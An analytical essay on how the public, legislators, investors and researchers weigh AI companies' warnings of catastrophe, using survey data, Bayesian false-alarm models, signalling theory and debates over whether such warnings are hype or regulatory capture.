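Only about a quarter of adults had an opinion of Amodei. Nearly everyone knows of Musk, but as much for cars, rockets and politics as for anything he has said about AI.

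OpenAI's ChatGPT is much better known than Altman, but Anthropic's Claude is hardly better known than Amodei. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51 percent had heard of Claude. When asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the federal government more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. If most people had not followed Anthropic's dispute with the government, they seem unlikely to have followed years of essays and interviews about catastrophe.

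People do not view AI companies equally, according to Axios (2026), which reports that Anthropic ranked 15th overall in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of the reputations of highly visible brands. A good reputation need not come from warnings, though. A 62-year-old woman from Ohio, quoted in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, liked Anthropic better than its rivals because it had refused the White House's demands. That record might lead her to expect the company to be stubborn, but not necessarily to predict disaster. Young Americans in an August 2026 poll, however, trusted Altman (31 percent), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (29) and Amodei (24) at fairly similar rates, according to TechSpot.

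Recognition also varies widely among the public. In the survey by Alvarez and colleagues, voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with a high school education or less. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans, and men about 12 points more likely than women. If people who have heard of Anthropic are also more likely to know its record, a warning from the company should surprise less educated voters, Republicans and women more often, though they may also be the least likely to come across it.

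All of these surveys predate the public argument about extinction in September 2026, so recognition has probably risen since. None of them asked which side people expected an AI company to take. They put an upper limit on how many people could have expectations based on the speaker's record, but anything more about those expectations is inference.

A journalist can also describe a speaker's record in half a sentence, so a reader who has never heard of Amodei may learn that he "has long warned" about AI in the same line that reports his latest warning. If the description comes first, the warning may not surprise the reader.

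### Legislators, investors and researchers

There seem to be no comparable figures for more specialized audiences, so one can only infer their expectations from what they read and whom they meet.

Legislators who work on technology have heard AI executives warn in person. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the technology could go badly wrong. Members who attended such hearings probably expect both warnings and proposals for how the government should respond. A member who works on farming or veterans' affairs may know no more about Anthropic than the average voter, and may depend on a staff member's summary. Because companies lobby them, legislators also have a strong category-based expectation that a company will ask for something it wants. If a company warned them without making a request, the lack of a request might surprise them more than the warning.

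Investors hear from companies mainly when the companies are raising money or reporting how they used it, and they expect confidence about growth. Securities law also requires companies to disclose material risks, so a frightening paragraph in a formal document would surprise few investors. The same words in a chief executive's speech could have more effect. An investor who specializes in AI will have heard them before, but the manager of a general pension fund might not have.

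AI researchers know the companies' records best. Many have read the companies' papers, know people who work there, and could predict which executives will warn about AI and which will scoff. They are unlikely to be surprised that Anthropic considers AI dangerous. But they can predict which side a speaker will take without knowing most of the details, so they could still be surprised by how soon Anthropic expects the danger, or by a specific failure in a specific system.

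*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* found that people rated sources as more reliable after hearing claims they expected. A researcher who already fears AI may therefore think better of a company for agreeing, even if the company's message didn't surprise them.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

A warning would be least expected from someone known for rejecting warnings. The most prominent example is Jensen Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that AI runs on. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". In September he told CBS News that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030, and that such predictions were irresponsible and had no basis in science.

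Huang's criticism of Altman and Amodei shows a listener dealing with a broken expectation. Warnings from "the people who are doing it" made no sense to him, so he concluded that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he did not know their motives. Wood had predicted this reaction to extreme positions. But Huang did suggest a motive in the same interview, saying that the companies calling for new laws really wanted relief from the laws that already apply to them.

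Huang's record is more mixed than his 0% figure suggests. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August he declined to call fears of AI a hoax and said that companies should pause or slow down if they felt out of control. He has also called safety "paramount". A listener who remembers those remarks would not be very surprised to hear him recommend caution. The 0% figure also applied only to the years up to 2030. Still, a prediction of catastrophe at any date would contradict what he said in July, and nobody who follows him would expect it.

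Such a warning would go against Nvidia's most obvious interest, because faster development sells more chips, and against the president, who in September called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Huang has had particular reason to stay on good terms with the government. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later, after Nvidia's board said that input from the government had left it confident he posed no national security risk. Listeners who know this should find it hard to attribute a warning from him to ambition or pressure.

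A cynical listener could dismiss a warning about AI agents escaping control as an advertisement. Nvidia released a safety platform for agents in September, and Hong points out that more security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips. A statement that companies should stop buying chips would be harder to dismiss this way.

The surprise might also be too great, as it seems to have been for some statements in Wood and Eagly's Watergate study. People who read that Huang feared extinction might first suspect a fake video or a misleading headline, and he would probably have to repeat himself before they believed it. Nearly half of American adults are not familiar with him and would hear only that the head of a chip company had called AI dangerous.

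Meta's record is more mixed. In a 2025 essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which systems it made freely available. A stronger warning from him would extend that position, but many people would judge it by what they know of Facebook. At least 92 percent of the voters surveyed by Alvarez and colleagues had heard of Meta, and probably few of them first heard of it through AI.

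Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He has argued for years that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. If he warned that these models could cause a catastrophe, he would be abandoning a scientific view as well as a public stance, and other researchers would know it. Even those who think him stubborn would be surprised, because they would not expect him to change his mind. But most of the public would see him as just another scientist with an opinion about AI.

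## How much an expected warning can still tell a listener

An AI researcher who expects Anthropic to warn again can still learn something from the warning, provided that the company's false-alarm rate is low. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much. It is simplest when beliefs are written as odds:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

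Someone who puts the chance of a danger at 10 percent gives it odds of 1 to 9. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 9 makes the odds even, so this person should now put the chance at 50 percent. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat the ratio as a measure of how informative evidence is. They imagine a listener who is 40 percent sure of a claim and hears one piece of evidence after another. If each piece has a ratio of 2, the first three raise the listener's confidence to 57, 73 and then 84 percent.

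Suppose a smoke detector sounds in 99 of every 100 fires and, because of burnt toast, on one of every 100 evenings without a fire. It is 99 times as likely to sound when there is a fire as when there isn't, a ratio of 99. Everyone in the house expects it to sound in a fire, and they run when it does. A faulty detector that is just as reliable in fires, but also sounds on half of all other evenings, has a ratio of about 2, and the family will soon ignore it because of the false alarms.

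A surprising warning can be worthless as evidence. If a man rolls dice every morning and, depending on the roll, announces the end of the world about one day in a thousand, his neighbors will be astonished when he does it but should learn nothing, because the dice would have fallen the same way in a safe world. A warning can also be strong evidence without being surprising. Suppose a smoke detector sounds in 99 percent of fires and 1 percent of the time when there is no fire. Someone who smells smoke and thinks a fire is as likely as not has a 50 percent chance of hearing the alarm. If it sounds, they should be 99 percent sure of a fire.

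Expectation does limit how far a warning can raise a listener's estimate of danger, though. The probability of danger after a warning can't be higher than the probability before it divided by the overall chance of hearing the warning. If a listener thought the danger 10 percent likely and the warning 50 percent likely, the warning should not raise their estimate of the danger above 20 percent. If they were certain they would hear the warning whatever the facts, it should not change their estimate at all. So it matters whether they expected a warning because they already thought the danger likely or because they thought this speaker would warn regardless.

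### Candid speakers, promoters and deniers

Listeners seldom know a speaker's false-alarm rate, but they may have some idea of what kinds of speaker there are. Suppose there are three. Candid speakers warn if the danger is real and otherwise say nothing. Promoters always warn. Deniers never warn of an unreal danger, and they admit a real one only one time in ten. If a listener thinks the speaker is candid with probability q and a promoter with probability m, then:

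likelihood ratio = (q + m + 0.1(1 − q − m)) ÷ m

The numerator adds up all the speakers who would warn of a real danger. Only promoters warn when there is no danger, so the false-alarm rate is m. The table shows how a warning affects a listener who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real and a 30 percent chance that the speaker is candid.

| Chance that the speaker is a promoter (m) | Chance of hearing a warning | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the danger after a warning | Belief that the speaker is candid after a warning |
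|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 19.4 | 68% | 53% |
| 10% | 14% | 4.6 | 34% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 1.64 | 15% | 6% |

In every row, the listener starts with the same confidence in the speaker's candor. Only the mix of promoters and deniers changes, and the warning is most persuasive where deniers are most common. A company's warning is therefore more believable when most companies in its industry play down the danger.

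Surprise does not make a warning stronger evidence, although the stronger warnings in this table are also the more surprising ones. This becomes clear if the listener knows which kind of speaker is talking. A warning from a known candid speaker proves the danger, and so does one from a known denier, because neither ever gives a false alarm. Yet the candid speaker is ten times as likely to warn. Silence from the candid speaker rules out the danger, while silence from the denier should lower the listener's belief in it only from 10 percent to 9.

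The arithmetic is the same whether a promoter is cynical or sincerely sees catastrophe everywhere, because a knowledge bias raises the false-alarm rate just as a reporting bias does. The model also makes the favorable assumption that candid speakers never make mistakes. If they wrongly warned of one unreal danger in ten, the result in the first row would drop from 68 percent to 46, while the last row would still round to 15. Small errors can weaken a strong warning this much because its strength comes from a very low false-alarm rate, which they can multiply.

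These numbers are invented, and no listener could say whether m is 2 percent or 10 percent for AI companies, whose motives critics dispute. The model is more useful for comparing situations than for deciding how worried to be.

It also shows that a listener should learn something from silence. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the same point about car advertisements. A viewer who expects an advertisement to raise their opinion of a car is already biased, since a reasonable person expects new information to leave their estimate unchanged on average. They may think better of the car for being advertised only if they would have thought worse of it without the advertisement. In the first row of the table, silence should lower the listener's belief from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent. People who notice warnings but not their absence will end up more alarmed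 than the evidence justifies.

A company that sometimes reassures people also shows that it is not a promoter, at least as the model defines one. Its next warning should carry more weight than one from a company that has never called anything safe.

### Two ways to use up a warning

Suppose the listener in the first row, now at 68 percent, hears the same company repeat its warning a year later. A candid speaker and a promoter would both repeat it. If a denier who has admitted the danger would too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 68 percent. Ten speeches about the same worry therefore don't count as ten of the pieces of evidence that Hahn and colleagues add up, though a speech that reported a new test result might count as a second piece.

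Suppose the listener reads a convincing article about how companies profit from such warnings, and raises m from 2 percent to 50 percent. The company's next warning will do little to persuade the listener, who must also reassess the old one. The listener should go back to 10 percent and apply the ratio of 1.64, which gives 15 percent. The old warning has lost most of its effect, although nobody has shown that AI is any safer.

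Listeners may be indifferent to a new warning because they have already absorbed the earlier ones or because they have come to suspect the motive behind them. People might call the warnings "used up" in both cases, and a survey that recorded only reactions to a new warning would find the same indifference. Asking listeners how likely they think the danger is would separate the two groups, because those who absorbed the warnings would still be worried, while suspicion would have undone the earlier persuasion in the rest.

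A first warning can make a listener suspicious of the speaker. In the first row of the table, it raises the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is a promoter from 2 percent to 35, because promoters warn so much more often than other speakers. If the company then warns of a second, unrelated danger that the listener also thought 10 percent likely, the ratio is only about 2.5, and the listener's belief in that danger rises to 22 percent. It would have risen to 68 percent if that warning had come first. The villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf knew that the earlier alarms were false, but here uncertainty alone is enough to weaken the second warning.

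If the first danger turns out to be real, the company's warnings regain nearly all their force, and the second warning raises the listener's estimate to 64 percent. Only warnings of failures short of extinction can build credibility this way, so a company has a reason to make some predictions that people can check soon.

### Advice from someone with a known leaning

In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert considers a decision maker who cares only about making the best choice but has imperfect knowledge and receives imperfect advice. Under some conditions, the best adviser is one who already leans the decision maker's way. The benefit comes from the rare occasions when this adviser recommends the opposite. Calvert does not assume that the adviser is cheaper or that bias is valuable in itself. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies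 the argument to foreign policy, where a leader may learn from a hawkish adviser's objection to a war what they could not have learned from a neutral adviser's.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a model simple enough to calculate by hand. A policy maker gains p + θ from a project, where p is her own enthusiasm for it and θ is unknown to her and equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and t. An adviser with enthusiasm a knows θ and recommends the project if a + θ is at least zero. If the adviser says no, the policy maker learns that θ is below −a, and on average it will be −(t + a) ÷ 2.

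Suppose t is 10 and p is 8, so the policy maker is very keen. If a neutral adviser (a = 0) says no, θ averages −5. The project is still worth 3 to her, so she ignores the advice. If an adviser as keen as she is (a = 8) says no, θ averages −9, the project is worth −1, and she gives it up. Only an adviser whose enthusiasm is above 6 can change her mind. In the same way, an investor committed to AI might reasonably ignore a call to stop from a critic who has always wanted companies to stop, but listen to the same call from an enthusiast.

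However, the keen adviser says yes nine times out of ten. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, points out that people who prefer like-minded advisers will mostly hear their existing views confirmed, which can polarize opinion.

The argument also requires the decision maker to know which way the adviser leans. If the enthusiast has secretly invested in a rival project, a "no" may mean very little. Advisers may also distort what they say when they know how the listener will react. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult either or both of two advisers, one politically aligned with the leader and one better informed but more biased. If the informed adviser is biased enough, the leader doesn't consult them. AI executives know that investors and legislators are listening, so their warnings are closer to this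 situation than to Calvert's.

### Why a hawk can sell peace

Voters face a similar problem when a leader knows more than they do. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) ask why leaders sometimes carry out policies they used to oppose. Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism and then opened relations with communist China. Menachem Begin, a hawkish Israeli prime minister, gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt.

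In a 1995 draft, Cukierman and Tommasi work through a referendum. A leader learns whether circumstances strongly favor concessions to an enemy, strongly favor toughness, or favor neither. Voters know the leader's leaning but not the circumstances. They see only the leader's proposal, which they accept or reject. The result depends on three assumptions:

- Strong circumstances matter enough to make leaders propose a policy they would normally dislike.
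- When circumstances favor neither side, leaders follow their own leanings.
- Each of the two strong circumstances has a probability, p, of less than one in three.

A hawk then proposes peace only when circumstances strongly favor it, so voters can be certain that they do. A dove proposes peace in those circumstances and also when they favor neither side. After a dove's proposal, the probability that circumstances strongly favor peace is p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability before the proposal. If p is 20 percent, the proposal raises the probability only to 25 percent, and voters reject the plan.

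The dove may be sincere and, this time, right. Cukierman and Tommasi compare the dove's difficulty to crying wolf, although the dove has told no lies. A company whose founders have always feared AI has the same difficulty, because listeners cannot tell whether it is responding to new evidence or following its usual inclination. The difficulty would disappear if people already thought the danger likely enough. Once p reaches one in three, voters have no reason to reject the dove's plan, so a warning needs an unexpected messenger only when listeners think the danger unlikely.

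The hawk's proposal also commits him, if voters accept it, to carrying out a policy he would regret if his claim were false. A company that warns makes no such commitment, which is one reason a halt might be more convincing.

Voters may know less about the leader's leaning than they do in this referendum model. In a second model, about elections, factions inside a party gain and lose influence out of public view. A hawkish party's peace plan might then mean only that its moderates have gained influence. An incumbent who adopts the opponents' policy also takes a risk, because convincing voters that circumstances have changed strengthens the case for the opponents, who wanted that policy all along. An AI company that persuades the public of the danger might likewise strengthen campaigners who want to close it down.

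The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Cukierman and Tommasi cite a survey of market reforms in which right-wing governments carried out only 3 of 13 cases, two of them under military dictatorships. But left-wing parties might simply have been in office when the crises came, and Cukierman and Tommasi acknowledge that Margaret Thatcher privatized British industry without surprising anyone. People also remember the famous reversals because they were surprising.

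*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes disputes about information, where everyone might agree if they knew the facts, from disputes about values. A hawk's support for peace can settle a question of fact. Similarly, a warning from someone who had always dismissed the danger could change people's estimates of the risk from AI, but it could not settle how much risk is worth taking for the benefits.

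### Surprising newspaper endorsements

Newspapers provide a better test because many of them endorse a candidate in the same election. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements influenced American voters more when they went against a newspaper's political leaning. In the working-paper version, Knight and Chiang (2008) used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns, covering 32,014 people who read 166 newspapers in the first campaign and 212 in the second. They compared readers surveyed before their newspaper's endorsement with those surveyed afterwards.

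They estimated each newspaper's leaning from its owner and from how its readers planned to vote before the endorsement. They then calculated how much an endorsement should tell a reader who allowed for that leaning. These are some of the results for 2000:

| Newspaper | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Endorsed | Readers persuaded to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
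| *Dallas Morning News* | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| *Washington Post* | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| *Denver Post* | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

Even the most predictable endorsement persuaded a few people. By the same formula, the *New York Times* would have persuaded about 5 percent of its readers if it had endorsed Bush, ten times the effect of endorsing Gore. But it was nine times as likely to endorse Gore, so the expected effects roughly cancel out. Readers who allow for a newspaper's leaning in this way cannot, on average, be pushed toward one party.

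Knight and Chiang calculated these effects for each newspaper from one overall estimate of the effect of credibility, rather than measuring them separately. The overall effect was statistically reliable, and it was stronger among moderates, who are presumably easier to persuade. When they treated all endorsements as equally credible, they found no reliable effect. But when they separated the two elections, the credibility effect was clearly different from zero only in 2004, and when they estimated newspapers' leanings another way, it was not clearly different from zero.

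The study cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of the false-alarm rate either. A newspaper that nearly always endorses Democrats is predictable, and it is also likely to endorse a weak one. Knight and Chiang found that a simpler measure, based only on how unlikely the endorsement was, also predicted readers' reactions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a source like the good smoke detector, which people expect to go off when something is wrong but which rarely gives a false alarm.

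### When the claim itself is hard to believe

In the cases discussed so far, speakers gained trust by saying what listeners did not expect from them. But a claim can also be unexpected because listeners think it is probably false, whoever makes it, and a speaker who makes such a claim may lose trust.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of several sources from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim from each. One source, Michael, was described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict, and he recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Across all topics, expected claims raised a source's rating by about 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by about 1.12.

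When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, expected claims again raised ratings of the source's reliability, but it was unclear whether unexpected claims lowered them. Ratings fell by about 0.2 points after unexpected claims, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. A third experiment, with 416 people, did not ask about reliability. Participants instead read one claim from a source and then judged a second, neutral claim from the same source. They rated the second claim 0.64 points out of 10 less convincing when the first was unexpected than when it was expected. Collins and colleagues could not establish how much of this gap came from distrust of the unexpected claim, because comparisons with people who had read no first claim were inconclusive.

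A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann shows how a claim can become more believable while its source becomes less so. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose a listener thinks a source has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and hears it make a claim that the listener considers 10 percent likely. The listener's belief in the claim should rise to 25 percent, but belief that the source is reliable should fall to 17 percent.

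Participants sometimes went further and believed a claim less after an unreliable source made it. Belief fell by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in another. In the model of candid speakers, promoters and deniers, a warning cannot lower belief in the danger, because promoters warn whether or not the danger is real. A warning could lower belief if listeners thought that companies with weak products were especially likely to warn, to make the products seem powerful. The likelihood ratio would then be below 1.

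The experiments used everyday claims about coughs, ovens and the weather, and the speakers gave up nothing by making them, so the results do not show whether a speaker's visible sacrifice would outweigh the loss of trust. But a warning of catastrophe can be unexpected in both ways, and listeners who disagree about the danger should then disagree about the speaker as well. In the last row of the earlier table, half of all speakers are promoters. With that mix of speakers, a listener who thought the danger 1 percent likely should move only to 1.6 percent after the warning, and their estimate of the chance that the speaker is candid should fall from 30 percent to less than 1 percent. A listener who already thought the danger 80 percent likely should move to 87 percent and trust the speaker slightly more than before.

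## What the public knows about which way a company's interest points

Whether listeners think a company is promoting itself depends partly on what they think it gains by warning. A driver knows that a mechanic earns more by replacing brakes than by leaving them alone. Few people could say as quickly whether an AI company gains or loses by warning that AI might kill everyone. It probably gains with some people and loses with others, and the warning goes against its interest only if the losses are larger. Listeners who don't know about the losses have no reason to think the company is sacrificing anything.

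### Reasons to warn and reasons to keep quiet

An AI company has at least five reasons to warn and four to keep quiet. Outsiders can see some of these reasons much better than others.

| What is at stake | How a warning might affect it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Helps: a technology that could end the world sounds worth a fortune | Share sales are public, but investors' reasons for buying are not |
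| Customers' interest | Helps: a dangerous system sounds capable | Very little |
| Recruitment | Helps: people who fear AI may prefer an employer who shares the fear | Very little, except to people in the field |
| Favorable rules | Helps, if the rules burden rivals more | Bills are public, but it takes an expert to work out who gains |
| Attention | Helps | Anyone can see the headlines |
| Sales | Hurts: cautious buyers may stay away | The motive is obvious, but the size of the loss is hidden |
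| Public acceptance | Hurts: frightened people may oppose the technology | Polls show how people feel about AI, but seldom why |
| Liability | Hurts: a victim's lawyer can cite the warning | Lawyers see it, but few other people think of it |
| Freedom from regulation | Hurts: legislators may act on the warning | Plain when a politician quotes the company, otherwise hard to see |

AI companies have a real interest in both publicity and sales, so someone who thinks mainly of headlines will find a warning self-serving, while someone who thinks mainly of sales will find it costly to the company.

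Anthropic disclosed many of its interests in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks to shareholders, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

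These pages are long, but they contain little about whether warning of AI's dangers hurts Anthropic. The company tells investors that its models could develop too quickly for its safety measures, and that accidents, regulation or damage to its reputation could follow. These events would be bad for the shares, but most of the harm would occur whether or not Amodei had ever given a warning. In a letter in the same filing, the founders present avoiding AI's dangers as a large part of the reason they started the company, so the danger is also part of the case for investing.

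The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the document differently. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down "quite a lot" and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If Anthropic thought that fear attracted investors, it had a strong reason to emphasize the danger here, so its restraint counts against the simplest version of the hype reading. This evidence isn't decisive, because lawyers shape such documents and investors had already heard the warnings elsewhere.

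Whether liability gives a company reason to warn or to stay silent is less clear than the table suggests. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer suing AI companies over copyright, writes in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that after Anthropic employees posted about extinction that September, journalists asked him whether AI companies had committed "crimes against humanity". He declined to comment, but the question shows how quickly a warning can turn into an accusation. In a negligence lawsuit, a company that had described a danger for years could hardly deny knowing about it. However, a warning could also lead to a government approval system that protects approved companies from lawsuits, and then a company's interest in avoiding liability would favor warning.

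### Warnings as advertisements

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". In his view, AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the investment pays only if people use AI in every part of their lives. They will do that only if they think the technology is good enough, and a warning that it could wipe out civilization implies that it can handle everyday tasks such as answering work emails. Serazio does not accuse anyone of lying, but he considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

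Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, is more suspicious of the companies' motives. Marx's 2026 essay, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, gives profit as the companies' reason for the warnings. Its summary describes stories of escaping AI agents and civilizational disaster as a way to get press and impress potential investors, and says the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also connects the warnings to a demand for unprecedented investment and treats extinction as a distraction from the damage AI already does.

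Some AI researchers agree. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports on a briefing that September at which Ramón López de Mántaras saw marketing, distraction and "an attempt to shirk responsibility" in the warnings. He argued that describing AI systems as autonomous and almost human makes them seem more powerful than they are to investors, customers and the public. Such descriptions may also shift some of the blame for an accident from the company to the machine, which gives companies another reason to use them.

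The hype argument is weak because it treats power as usefulness. A business that wants help with email needs software that follows instructions, and a system that might escape its makers' control sounds like a poor purchase. A warning that a model can find security flaws may well impress buyers, but they should worry if they hear that nobody can reliably control it. The argument is more convincing about investors, who may care less about what the product does this year than about how large the industry could become.

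Evidence about timing is also weak. Quartz allowed that the argument in Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk might be sincere, but called the essay's timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic had updated Claude the same day. AI companies release updates so often that the essay would have coincided with one on many other dates. Serazio points out that the alarm of 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This shows that fear did not keep investors away, but investors could also have been responding to what the models could do.

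Marx's version and Serazio's differ in what could refute them. If companies warn in order to make money, as in Marx's version, they should stop when warnings start to cost them money, and documents showing that executives privately thought the danger trivial would settle the question in his favor. Serazio's version doesn't depend on what executives believe, so proof of their sincerity wouldn't count against it. It could still be wrong about the effect of the warnings, if investors and customers were indifferent to them or frightened by them.

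### Warnings as a bid for favorable rules

David Sacks made the best-known charge of regulatory capture in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, explains that such a strategy would frighten legislators into passing regulations that rich companies can meet and new competitors cannot.

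Anthropic denied the charge of regulatory capture. *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rebutted the charge and that Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, defended the company.

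By September 2026, Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI czar and now suspected the companies of wanting to form a cartel. Amodei and others were calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced systems together. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. The European Union also opted for product liability in 2025. From December 9, 2026, it applies strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless.

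In 2025, AI companies that issued warnings supposedly wanted state rules that startups could not afford. In 2026, they supposedly wanted permission to cooperate and protection from lawsuits. An outsider can test either claim only by studying the proposals. A rule with the same fixed cost for every company would favor large ones, but it would not keep small companies out if they were exempt. Few voters will read a bill closely enough to find such an exemption.

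Critics of the warnings also have interests, so a listener who looks for financial motives will find them on both sides. The Decoder describes Sacks as a venture capitalist, and startup investors may gain from lighter regulation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the claim that AI safety is a "psyop" because they want AI left unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the opposite message.

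### Replies to the charge of a plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all of these stories "clearly false" and argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with LeCun, now campaign publicly about the danger, and Hinton left Google to do so.

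If people with nothing to sell give the same warning, a wish to sell cannot be the only reason for it. The executives' honesty then matters less, because someone persuaded by Bengio doesn't need to trust Amodei. Executives could still be dishonest, since they can repeat a warning that academics sincerely believe without believing it themselves. Alexander shows that many outsiders are worried, but he gives no survey figure for company employees, so he has not shown that outsiders are as worried as employees are.

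His evidence is also consistent with a shared knowledge bias. Academics who have spent their careers on AI may overestimate its power even if they own no shares in AI companies. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball similarly argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Ball's criticism is aimed at people in the industry, but its reasoning also applies to the academics in the survey.

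Alexander's best evidence that the leaders are not lying is that they had the same fears before they had companies, so they could not have invented the fears to raise share prices. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with other worried people, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he talked on a podcast about getting rival organizations to cooperate on safety.

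But the longer someone has held a conviction, the easier it is to suspect that it biases their view of the evidence. Readers of the speech in Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's study thought the former environmental lawyer was sincere, but still doubted that he was right. Amodei's record similarly removes a reporting bias but strengthens the case for a knowledge bias. It also doesn't show that money plays no part today. Many people feared AI in 2013, and investors may have given the most money to those whose fears made the best story. In that case, the industry would be more alarmed than the evidence justifies even if every founder were sincere.

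Alexander also says the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", and some of what has happened to Anthropic supports him. Its warnings helped provoke an attack from the White House, and a company that advertises its product as a possible cause of extinction invites restrictions on the product. A sensible company that wanted to lie would probably have chosen a less damaging lie. But companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a strategy that angers officials could still be worthwhile if it raised enough money.

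Unlike the others, this reply gives listeners a reason to trust the companies more. Listeners who accept that warnings hurt a company more than they help it should give more credence to the facts it reports, because it is speaking against its own interest. They may still suspect that its judgment is biased, since people who are sincerely mistaken also make sacrifices for their beliefs.

People who believe the companies are sincere do not always trust them more. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagrees with Alexander about what worried employees should do. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he says it is natural to ask whether people who sincerely expect disaster and keep building anyway are a "death cult". He takes the danger seriously but distrusts the belief that "we are the good guys" and so must build the technology first. Unlike Ball, who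 thinks insiders misjudge the technology, Buterin thinks they misjudge themselves. Someone who agrees with him can believe a company's warning and still reject its plan.

### Recognizing a tactic

Suppose a waiter tells a diner that the fish is not very good tonight and recommends a cheaper dish. The diner is grateful, trusts the waiter's advice on wine and leaves a large tip. A friend later explains that some waiters do this at every table. The next time a waiter criticizes the fish, the diner takes it as a sales technique. The fish may really be bad, but the advice no longer seems to go against the waiter's interest.

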